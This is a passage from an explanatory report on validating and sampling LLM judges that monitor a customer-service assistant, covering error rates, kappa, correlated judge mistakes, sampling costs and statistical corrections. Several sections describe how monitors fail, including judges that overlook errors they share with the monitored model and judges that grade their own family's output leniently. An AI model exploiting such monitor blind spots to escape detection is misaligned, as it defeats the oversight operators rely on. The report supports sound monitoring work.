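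Specificity needs an interval too, because a small error in estimating it can greatly change the expected number of false alarms on live traffic. If the judge wrongly flags 6 of 300 acceptable conversations, its estimated specificity is 98%, with an interval from about 96% to 99%. With 99,000 acceptable conversations a day, that narrow interval corresponds to anywhere from roughly 700 to 4,300 daily false alarms.

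### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many studies report how often the judge and the reviewers agree. This is the judge's accuracy measured against the reviewers' labels, so a judge that never flags anything still scores 99% when reviewers label 1% of conversations as failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the judge and the human labels agree, and p_e is the share expected if each gave verdicts at its usual rates but without regard to the case. For the judge that never flags, both shares are 0.99, so kappa is 0.

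The judge in the earlier illustration, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, agrees with the reviewers on 97.8% of live conversations. Agreement expected by chance is 96.3%, so its kappa is 0.41. If the company tests the same judge on a set in which half the cases are failures, observed agreement falls to 89%, expected agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.78. A kappa therefore means little without the failure rate in the set used to calculate it.

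Kappa also treats misses and false alarms alike. Suppose two judges are tested on 100 failures and 100 acceptable conversations. Judge A misses 20 failures and raises no false alarms, while judge B catches every failure but wrongly flags 20 acceptable conversations. Both have a kappa of 0.8. On the company's live traffic, where 1% of conversations fail, judge A would flag 0.8% of conversations and judge B would flag 20.8%.

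Arawjo shows that "substantial agreement" with human labels, by convention a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80, does not make it safe to treat a judge's scores as if people had given them. Researchers often cite such a figure as grounds for doing so. In one demonstration, a researcher using a real judge with substantial agreement would have published a false finding, even though the study design included several judges, a held-out set and two human raters. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest, for many measures of agreement, when agreement was "almost perfect". A judge can agree closely with people over all cases and still have a small but consistent bias towards one of the systems being compared. With enough judged cases, that bias will appear as a real difference in a standard test. Even when kappa is good, researchers therefore still need to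 correct the flag rate for the judge's errors.

### Flagged cases and enriched sets

If a company with few reviewers has them check only the conversations the judge flags, it can measure the judge's precision but not its sensitivity. In the earlier illustration, the reviewers would find the precision of 29%, but they would not see the 200 missed failures, which are all among the 97,220 conversations that nobody opened. They would have seen the same flags if the judge had missed 2,000 failures. To measure sensitivity, the company needs failures that somebody found without using the judge.

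A set enriched with failures has the opposite weakness. It is good for measuring sensitivity, but its precision is wrong for live traffic. On 100 failures and 100 acceptable conversations, the same judge would raise 80 correct flags and 2 false alarms, a precision of 98%. Precision depends on how common the failure is:

precision = (sensitivity × failure rate) / (sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate))

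This gives a precision of 98% when the failure rate is 50%, and 29% when it is 1%. A vendor may honestly advertise 98% precision from a balanced test set, but that figure would not hold on live traffic.

Sensitivity and specificity do not change with the failure rate in this way, but they can change with the kind of case. If the 30 known failures came from customer complaints, the measured sensitivity of 90% applies to failures that customers complain about, and it may be lower for subtler ones.

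### When the experts disagree

All of these checks assume that the human label is correct. That assumption is reasonable for the refund rule, since the policy states the number of days, but it is much harder to justify in medicine.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used judges on medical text. Two of these are benchmarks that involved unusually many experts, HealthBench with 262 physicians and MedHELM with 49 clinicians. On HealthBench, agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 in macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, here with one expert's verdicts as the standard for another's, and macro-F1 averages the scores for the possible verdicts. Two people tossing coins would score about 0.5 if both verdicts were equally common. Macro-F1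 is not a percentage of agreement, so Li and colleagues were wrong to read 0.73 as disagreement on 27% of cases when they set an error threshold.

On MedHELM, the intraclass correlation between clinicians was 0.43, so roughly 43% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the clinicians and from chance.

The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Their macro-F1 against physicians on HealthBench was 0.57 to 0.71, and a panel of judges reached an intraclass correlation of 0.47 on MedHELM. Li and colleagues conclude that a judge near these levels may be limited more by the difficulty of the task than by its own faults, and that researchers should first report agreement between experts as a baseline. This seems right, but equal agreement doesn't make the judge equivalent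 to a physician, because a judge may make the same mistake on every case of a certain kind across all of the traffic, whereas different physicians may err in different directions.

Mistaken labels distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when failures are rare. Suppose the company had reviewers label all 100,000 conversations. They recognise all 1,000 real failures but also wrongly label 1% of the acceptable conversations as failures, which adds 990. A perfect judge would flag only the 1,000 real failures, so its sensitivity measured against the 1,990 labelled failures would appear to be 50%. In a set of 100 real failures and 100 acceptable conversations, the same reviewers would add just one wrong label, and the perfect judge's sensitivity would appear to be 99%. If the company can't afford two reviewers for every case, it should at least have a second person check every case that the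 first one labels as a failure.

Reviewers still disagree about some cases after discussing them. Li and colleagues recommend structured deliberation instead of a simple majority vote, and suggest treating persistent disagreement as real uncertainty, expressed as a range. The company could calculate sensitivity both with and without the contested cases. Suppose the judge caught 27 of 30 clear failures and flagged 4 of 10 other cases on which the reviewers never agreed. Its sensitivity is 90% if those 10 were acceptable and 78% (31 of 40) if they were failures. A wide gap between the two figures suggests that the definition of the failure is a bigger problem than the judge.

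### How often healthcare studies checked their judges

Validation was often limited even in a field where mistakes can injure people. Li and colleagues found that 13 of the 49 studies (27%) involved no human experts. In the other 36, the median number of experts was three, and only five studies had 20 or more. Six studies did not state the experts' credentials. Thirty-six studies did no bias testing, and only two tested whether the judge favoured its own output. None examined whether a judge's performance stayed stable over time.

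The number of experts is an imperfect measure of quality. Three careful reviewers with a clear definition and 300 failures to review would tell a hospital more than 20 reviewers with 10. Li and colleagues propose no fixed number, and recommend adding reviewers until each new one changes the agreement statistic by less than about 0.05. The studies don't show how hospitals check judges in daily use, since only one of the 49 had reached production, but they do show that even researchers who publish their methods frequently skip this check.

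### Mistakes that the judge and the monitored system share

Thirty-six of the 49 studies used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 used no other family. Li and colleagues worry that a judge trained on the same material as the system it evaluates may not recognise that system's errors, which they call the shared ignorance problem. The judge then doesn't penalise those errors, so the two models agree and the agreement looks like good performance.

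Suppose a new law gives online customers longer to return goods, and both the assistant and the judge learned from text written before the law. The assistant states the old return period and the judge approves. A human reviewer who knows the new law would catch the mistake, but a third model used in place of the human reviewers probably would not, since it may have learned the old rule too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models,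 even when they came from different companies. The tendency may well be strong on specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the overlap in mistakes, because they give every model the same tempting wrong option.

Kim and colleagues also tested how this affects judging, using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It did this more for models from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Giving the judge the refund policy reduces this danger because it can rely on the document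 instead of its memory, but some criteria have no such document.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also show the family bias described earlier, which includes favouring its own answers. This is hard to measure because a good model may rank its own answers highly simply because they are good. The solution is to compare how different judges rate the same answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to every question with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for the smaller of the two Qwen models and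 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names did not prevent this, and showing them on 200 of the questions reduced the effect by only 0.09 places. The physicians' review was incomplete, so it is not known whether a judge's rankings or those of the other judges were closer to expert opinion.

Monitoring doesn't involve ranking, and the same judges' scores are less alarming than their rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 lower. But these differences partly reflect how generously each judge scores all answers.

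The closest match to monitoring is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which 12 judges decided whether single outputs met fixed criteria, many of which a program could verify. A judge's miss rate is the share of failed criteria that it marked as met. The paper divides each judge's miss rate on its own output by its miss rate on output from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

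On a set of programming problems, ten of the judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2, GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6, and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. GPT-5's ratio may be high partly because the mistakes a strong programming model still makes are hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only cases of similar difficulty, its ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and to 0 in the easiest. With simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the effect was statistically clear for only two of the judges. On medical conversations, both Llama judges were harsher on their own output than on other models' output.

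Judges also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues tested four older families of open models and never let a judge assess its own output. A judge still gave answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from the other families gave them. One possible cause is familiarity, since each word of an answer from the same family was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability and a clearer one with the judge's ability to recognise its own writing, so the cause is still uncertain.

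The invented company should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity on its own assistant's conversations. A judge that catches 90% of the failures in another model's replies may catch fewer if the assistant runs on the same model as the judge. Li and colleagues recommend choosing a judge from a different family. This helps, but only partly, because models from different families also make similar mistakes.

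### Two judges that miss the same failures

A natural response to an imperfect judge is to add a second and act if either flags a conversation. Suppose each judge misses 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each judge and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Of the company's 1,000 ordinary failures a day, 55 would get past both judges instead of 10. The second judge would still be useful, since one judge alone would miss 100, but it would achieve only half of the reduction that independence promised.

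A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families classify the relationship between pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

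effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9, the result is about 2.2. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Mixing model families hardly helped, and the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from two different companies. Many of the sentence pairs they labeled are ambiguous, which could make the judges look worse than they are. But even on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

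Other studies found similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product descriptions in online shops, 21 judges provided about as much as 2.6. The correlation between the SynthAVE judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped more than it did in Kohli's study. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies, although surprising events would make any group of forecasters wrong at the same time.

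However, independence between judges is useful to a company only as a means of catching failures. A single stronger judge that misses 4% of failures would miss 40 a day, fewer than the 55 missed by the correlated pair. Two such judges would together miss about 28, even if their misses correlated at 0.7. So better models could miss fewer failures in total even though, as Kim and colleagues found, they make more similar mistakes.

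The evidence mostly supports this reply. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the full panel on every dataset, and beat it by 6.5 points on one. On Colombian law, the best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, against 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models. GPT-5, which had the ratio of 20, was also the most accurate of the 12 judges on those programming problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel did better than any of its members. A majority vote also differs from acting whenever any one judge flags a problem, which catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

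A company can identify the strongest judge only by comparing several judges' verdicts with human labels. Other models would probably miss most of the failures that two strong judges both miss, so the company would also need people to read some of the conversations that no judge has flagged.

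## Choosing which conversations to judge

The invented company could have its judge read all 100,000 conversations a day or only a sample. The company's staff can read far fewer than 100,000. How many conversations the judge needs to read, and which ones, depends on the judge's price and on what the company wants to find out.

### What it costs to judge everything

Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than an average word. Suppose the judge reads 5,000 tokens per conversation (the trace, the refund policy and its instruction) and writes 200. It would then read 500 million tokens and write 20 million per day. The table uses the autumn 2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing*. Both companies halve the price for batches of requests whose results can wait.

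| Judge | Price per million tokens, in / out | All 100,000 conversations | The same in batches | A sample of 1,000, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $60 a day | $30 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $124 | $62 | $1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,200 | $600 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4,800 | $2,400 | $48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $60 |

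Cost is a very good reason to sample conversations when judging them all would cost $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year, but hardly a reason at $30 a day. Using ten judges for ten kinds of failure costs ten times as much, and a GPT-6 Astra judge that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 200-token reply would cost $16,000 a day. Reusing text makes judging cheaper, because Anthropic charges much less for text its servers have recently processed. If the policy and the instruction make up 2,000 of the 5,000 tokens, reusing them cuts the daily cost of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from $1,200 to about $820.

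These figures go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July, so the $124 in the table would have been about $620 before the cut. In April, *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) described having a judge read every trace of a large system as too expensive. The cheapest models are now inexpensive enough to do this, though the strongest may still not be.

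Human reviewers' time is a tighter limit. If a reviewer needs three minutes per conversation, reading one day's traffic would take 5,000 hours, and reading 1,000 conversations would take 50. So even a company whose judge reads every conversation has to choose a sample for its reviewers.

### Estimating a rate and finding bad cases

To estimate how often the assistant fails, the company needs a sample in which every conversation had a known chance of being selected. The simplest is a random sample, which gives every conversation the same chance. The company may instead want to find failures so that engineers can repair the search for coats or staff can contact the affected customers. That sample should contain as many failures as possible, and it doesn't need to resemble the rest of the traffic.

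For example, 1,000 random conversations might contain about 10 ordinary failures, while 1,000 conversations that ended in a complaint might contain 300. The second sample would give engineers thirty times as many failures to study, but it would be almost useless for estimating the overall failure rate. A manager who saw "30%" on a dashboard without knowing how the company had selected the conversations could greatly overestimate that rate.

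### The margin of error of a random sample

Suppose the judge flags 40 of 1,000 random conversations, a flag rate of 4%. The 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(f × (1 − f) / n)

where f is the flag rate and n is the number of judged conversations. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points either way, so the judge would probably flag between 2.8% and 5.2% of all the day's conversations. This is the bell-curve formula that fails on small validation sets, but it works well with 40 flags and 960 unflagged conversations.

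The total amount of traffic hardly affects the margin of error. A sample of 1,000 is about as precise for 10 million conversations as for 100,000. Sample size matters more, but the company has to judge four times as many conversations to halve the margin.

The guide from hamel.dev recommends tracking such intervals and investigating when the lower end crosses a threshold. If the company's threshold were 3%, a flag rate of 4% would not trigger an investigation in a sample of 1,000, where the interval starts at 2.8%, but it would in a sample of 4,000, where the interval starts at 3.4%. This rule keeps staff from investigating chance variation in common failures, but it would be a poor rule for data disclosures, where one confirmed case is reason enough to investigate.

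The margin covers only the luck of the draw. The judge's own errors come on top, and a larger sample does not reduce them.

The formula also assumes that each conversation adds independent information. This may not hold if the company selects customers at random and judges everything each of them wrote, as it might to catch failures that span a session. Someone who received the wrong refund rule once may well ask again and receive it again. The formula that converted nine judges into about two independent ones also works for conversations:

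effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of conversations per customer and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on one customer's conversations. For example, 1,000 conversations from 200 customers with a correlation of 0.2 carry as much information as 556 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

A single heavy user can also raise the failure rate. If one business customer's software sent 2,000 near-identical requests a day and the assistant got them all wrong, the rate would rise by 2 percentage points, even though the problem affected only that customer. The company may therefore want to report the share of customers affected as well as the share of conversations.

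### Rare failures and the rule of three

A random sample of 1,000 is much less useful for finding the 20 severe failures a day. Each has a 1% chance of being sampled, so the chance of missing all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would have to judge about 14,000 conversations that day.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in testing models before release. Its method used a batch of 1,024 labelled outputs for each failure rate. Most ordinary random samples of the same size contained no failures.

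A sample without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the company judges 1,000 conversations and finds no severe failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 conversations a day, even with a perfect judge. That is fifteen times the true number in the example.

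To bring the upper bound down to 0.02%, or 20 conversations a day, the company needs about 15,000 conversations without a failure. It could collect them over 15 days at 1,000 a day, provided the failure rate stays the same. But if the assistant discloses someone's data 20 times a day, 15,000 conversations will contain three disclosures on average, and the company has only a 5% chance of seeing none. It can expect to demonstrate a rate below 0.02% only if the true rate is well below that.

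### Judging high-risk conversations more often

The company may know where severe failures are most likely. Suppose 2,000 of the day's 100,000 conversations are high-risk because they involve a change to a customer's account. In a stratified sample, the company divides the traffic into high-risk and other conversations, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

In this illustration, the judge reads 500 conversations from each group. It flags 40 of the high-risk ones (8%) and 10 of the others (2%). Pooling the two samples gives 50 flags in 1,000 conversations, or 5%. That figure is much too high for all traffic, because half of the sample comes from the high-risk group, which makes up only 2% of conversations.

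To correct this, the company weights each group by its share of the traffic:

0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.12%

Each sampled high-risk conversation represents 4 conversations, and each of the others represents 196. The 50 flags therefore represent 40 × 4 + 10 × 196 = 2,120 conversations out of 100,000.

The stratified sample is less precise for the overall flag rate than a simple random sample of the same size. Its margin of error is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.9, because only 500 conversations represent 98% of the traffic. But the company now knows the high-risk group's flag rate to within about 2.4 points. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have included only about 20 high-risk conversations.

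Separate rates matter because an average can hide a serious change in a small group. If the flag rate in the high-risk group doubled to 16%, the overall rate would rise only from 2.12% to 2.28%, which is easy to miss. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* (2026), quality declined mildly in one group of cases, on a criterion where the cheap judge could not detect the decline. A stronger judge scored 10, 20 or 30% of all cases. Statistical software that tracked each group separately detected the decline at all three scoring rates, while software that pooled the groups never detected it.

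Strata can also help decide which cases people review. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes that a judge score every case and people score a subsample, with more human reviews for the types of case where the judge's score predicts the human score poorly.

### Giving each conversation its own chance of selection

Importance sampling goes further. The company gives each conversation its own chance of selection, which is higher if some score suggests a failure, and then corrects for the unequal chances:

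estimated flag rate = (1 / N) × Σ (1 / chance of selection)

Here N is the total number of conversations, and the sum runs over the sampled conversations that the judge flagged. A flagged conversation with a 10% chance of selection counts as 10 conversations, and one with a 0.5% chance counts as 200.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, measured how much labeling these methods save. They repeatedly drew samples from six datasets on which conventional classifiers had made known mistakes, and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones. On a proprietary dataset where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, a random sample of 500 would contain about two mistakes. With 500 labels, stratified sampling was 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, importance sampling 4.2 times, and a combination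 of the two 6.3 times. Random sampling would need roughly 3,200 labels to produce an estimate as good as the combined method's.

The gains varied widely. On a dataset of handwritten digits, stratified sampling was no better than random sampling, while the combination was about nine times as efficient. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. A customer-service company would probably gain less than the best of these results, because the classifiers' scores helped predict their mistakes, while an assistant that confidently quotes the wrong return period may show no sign of the error. A cheap judge's confidence might serve as the score, but this study did not test that.

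A bad score can distort the estimate. If the company gives a conversation a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection and the judge flags it, that flag counts as 1,000 conversations and raises the estimated rate by a percentage point. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, some importance-sampling estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because one rare failure dominated them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by drawing part of the sample from the original distribution. If the company chose 200 of its 1,000 conversations at random, every conversation would have at least a 0.2% chance of selection, and no flag could count as more than 500 conversations.

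A conversation's chance of selection can also change as results come in, which is called adaptive sampling. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* relies on failures being concentrated among certain kinds of test question. It draws some questions, finds which kinds the model failed on, draws more of those, and repeats. The weights then turn the results into an estimate for all questions. The company could similarly start with a random sample, notice that many failures involve clothing returns, and sample more conversations about them the next day. It would have to record each conversation's chance of selection at the time, because it needs those chances to calculate the weights.

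Adaptation needs enough labels to learn from. On the handwritten digits, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that adaptive importance sampling beat their fixed combination by a modest amount with 100 labels and by more with 1,400. On the breast-cancer data, with only 50 labels, the fixed combination was better.

### Using complaints, keywords and other triggers

When the purpose is to find failures, the company can drop the weights and select conversations that look suspicious. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) compares five ways of choosing traces. The table applies them to the conversation in which the assistant wrongly told a customer she had 30 days to return a coat.

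| Method | What it selects | Would it select the coat conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any trace, with equal chance | As likely as any other |
| Clustering by content | Examples from each group of similar traces | Perhaps, if coat returns form a group of their own |
| Extreme values | Unusually slow or long traces, or ones with many tool calls | No, because it was short and fast |
| Classifier | Traces that another model marks as likely failures | Only if that model can recognise a wrong return period |
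| User feedback | Traces with negative ratings | Probably not that day, because the customer believed the answer |

A keyword trigger has similar limits. Searching for "refund" or "return" would find the coat conversation along with thousands that were handled correctly, while searching for "wrong" or "complaint" would miss it. Triggers work best for failures with a visible symptom, such as a message from a customer saying she can see someone else's address.

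Chen and colleagues measured how much targeted selection improves on random selection. They used stored traces from τ-bench, a test in which simulated airline and retail customers talk to an agent with tools. They drew 100 traces at random, 100 from traces with at least ten customer messages, and 100 using a score based on signals that software can detect without a language model. These signals include a customer rephrasing a request or asking for a human, an agent repeating itself, a tool call that returns nothing, and a customer saying thank you.

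Three annotators decided by majority vote whether each trace would give a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. They did not know how each trace had been selected.

| Sample of 100 traces | Useful to a developer | Agent failed the task | Labels per useful trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54 | 37 | 1.85 |
| At least ten customer messages | 74 | 70 | 1.35 |
| Signals | 82 | 52 | 1.22 |

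The signals yielded 1.52 times as many useful traces as random selection for the same amount of labelling. Their lead over the ten-message filter could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The filter also collected more failed tasks than the signals did (70 compared with 52), so a company that wants to find failures might do better with this cruder method. The signals were most helpful for tasks the agent completed, where they found more cases of inefficient or improper behaviour. The annotators agreed only moderately on which traces were useful.

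The factor of 1.52 is hard to apply to a real company. More than half of the random traces were useful, so even a perfect method could have improved on random selection by at most a factor of 1.85. Where 1% of conversations fail, there is much more room for improvement, but the study doesn't show how much the signals would help. Real customers also behave less predictably than simulated ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals miss traces that are fluent and unremarkable but factually wrong, and the coat conversation is one of these.

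Reviewers' labels can guide the search too. In a demonstration by Shankar, a coding agent groups traces by content and selects examples from each group for a person to label. As labels arrive, the agent updates its list of failure types and looks for similar cases or for different failures. This is a form of active learning, in which software asks people to label the cases it would learn the most from. It suits a team that doesn't yet know how its assistant fails, but the share of failures among the collected examples is not an estimate of the failure rate.

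### Sampling rates and filters in monitoring products

In Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic*, an operator sets up a rule with filters, a sampling rate and one or more judges. The software shows how much traffic matched the filters over the past seven days and what the judge would cost, so the operator can lower the sampling rate if necessary.

Databricks' *Set up production monitoring* recommends a sampling rate of 1.0, meaning every trace, for safety and security checks, and 0.05 to 0.2 for expensive judges. The invented company's numbers support the first recommendation. At a rate of 0.05, the sample would miss all 20 of the day's severe failures on about 36% of days. At 0.2, it would nearly always include at least one, but would miss 16 on average.

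Filters narrow the traffic before sampling. In LangChain's documentation, a sampling rate of 0.1 selects 10% of the runs that pass the filter, not 10% of all traffic. A filter might keep only runs with negative feedback, a certain tool call or a low score from another judge. An example in Databricks' documentation keeps only traces with the status "OK". An operator who copied it would leave out every conversation in which the software recorded an error, and the flag rate would apply only to the remaining conversations.

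Spending limits can also distort a sample. LangChain lets operators cap a judge's weekly cost. When spending reaches the cap, the software pauses the judge until 00:00 UTC on Monday or until someone raises the limit. If a busy week used up the budget by Friday, the sample would contain no weekend conversations. A lower sampling rate all week would cost the same without leaving that gap.

Some products let operators set different sampling rates for different customers. Splunk's software checks an operator's list of rules from top to bottom and applies the first that matches. For example, a rule might select 100% of traces for a named customer, with a default rate for everyone else. Suppose one large client has 5,000 of the day's 100,000 conversations, and the company judges all of them along with 5% of the rest. The client then accounts for 5% of the traffic but 51% of the judged conversations,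 so the company would have to reweight the results to get the overall flag rate, as it would for a stratified sample.

Two judges are also easier to compare when they read the same sample. Wochinger (2026) announced in *Consistent evaluator sampling* in August that two judges in Langfuse with the same filters and a 10% sampling rate now score the same 10% of traffic. If two judges would each flag 4% of all traffic but scored separate samples of 1,000 conversations, their measured flag rates could differ by 1.7 percentage points by chance. A shared sample also lets the company read the conversations on which the judges disagree.

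### Why reviewers need random audits

If a company selects conversations only by trigger, some have no chance of being selected, and no weighting can correct for that. Its engineers would keep finding the failures their triggers were designed to find. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend including some random traces in every batch. A random audit is a review of randomly chosen traffic, including conversations no check has flagged, in which reviewers may discover failures that nobody thought to look for.

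The company needs such audits even if its judge reads every conversation, because the failures the judge misses are in the conversations it doesn't flag. But finding them takes a lot of reading. In the earlier illustration, the judge missed 200 ordinary failures among 97,220 unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 490. A reviewer who read 300 of these at random would have a better than even chance of finding no failures. By the rule of three, that result would still be compatible with as many as about 970 missed failures a day. To find around ten, reviewers would have to read nearly 4,900 unflagged conversations, which would take more than 240 hours at three minutes each.

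## Estimating the true failure rate from an imperfect judge

Suppose the company's judge flags 4% of conversations. If the company knows how often the judge raises false alarms and misses failures, it can estimate the true failure rate from this flag rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The flag rate consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

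Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × failure rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. To estimate the failure rate, one subtracts the false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable cases the judge flags) from the flag rate, then divides by the difference between the share of failures the judge flags and the false-alarm rate. If that difference is zero, the judge's flags contain no information about the failure rate.

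In the first illustration, the judge had a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 98% and a flag rate of 2.78%. The formula gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 1%, the true failure rate.

The flag rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which false alarms and misses cancel out:

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

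A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity has a flag rate equal to the true failure rate only when the true rate is about 23%. The flag rate overestimates lower failure rates and underestimates higher ones.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, and the classifier flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 labelled skills, the classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. At those rates, false positives and false negatives cancel out when about 25% of skills are vulnerable. The flagged share was close to this crossing point, so correcting for the errors raised the estimate only to 26.5%, even though the classifier was probably wrong about some 9% of the skills.

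### Small errors in specificity

When failures are rare, the correction is much larger and depends almost entirely on the judge's specificity. The table shows the true failure rate implied by a 4% flag rate for different judges.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 1.15% |
| 90% | 98% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 97% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 97% | 1.0% |

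A one-point change in the judge's specificity is enough to double the estimated failure rate or reduce it to zero, while a 20-point change in sensitivity makes little difference. With 99,000 acceptable conversations and 1,000 failures a day, each percentage point of specificity changes the number of false alarms by 990, while each point of sensitivity changes the number of correct flags by 10.

The company rarely knows the judge's specificity to within a percentage point. In an earlier example, the judge wrongly flagged 6 of 300 acceptable conversations, which gave an interval for specificity of about 96% to 99%. With a flag rate of 2.78% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to 2.6%.

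Correcting a mediocre judge's estimate can take more human work than not using a judge. Suppose the company wants to know its failure rate to within half a percentage point either way. If the judge's specificity is 97%, the company would need human labels on about 5,900 acceptable conversations, even if it already knew the judge's sensitivity exactly. If it had reviewers label a random sample of traffic instead, it would need only about 1,750 labels.

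### Estimates of zero and very rare events

The formula also gives a negative estimate when the judge flags fewer conversations than its measured false-alarm rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge's measured specificity was 96.8%, so the study set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the judge called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. But that specificity was measured on only 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which the judge got wrong, so the true value could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. An estimate of zero therefore means only that false alarms could explain all of the flags.

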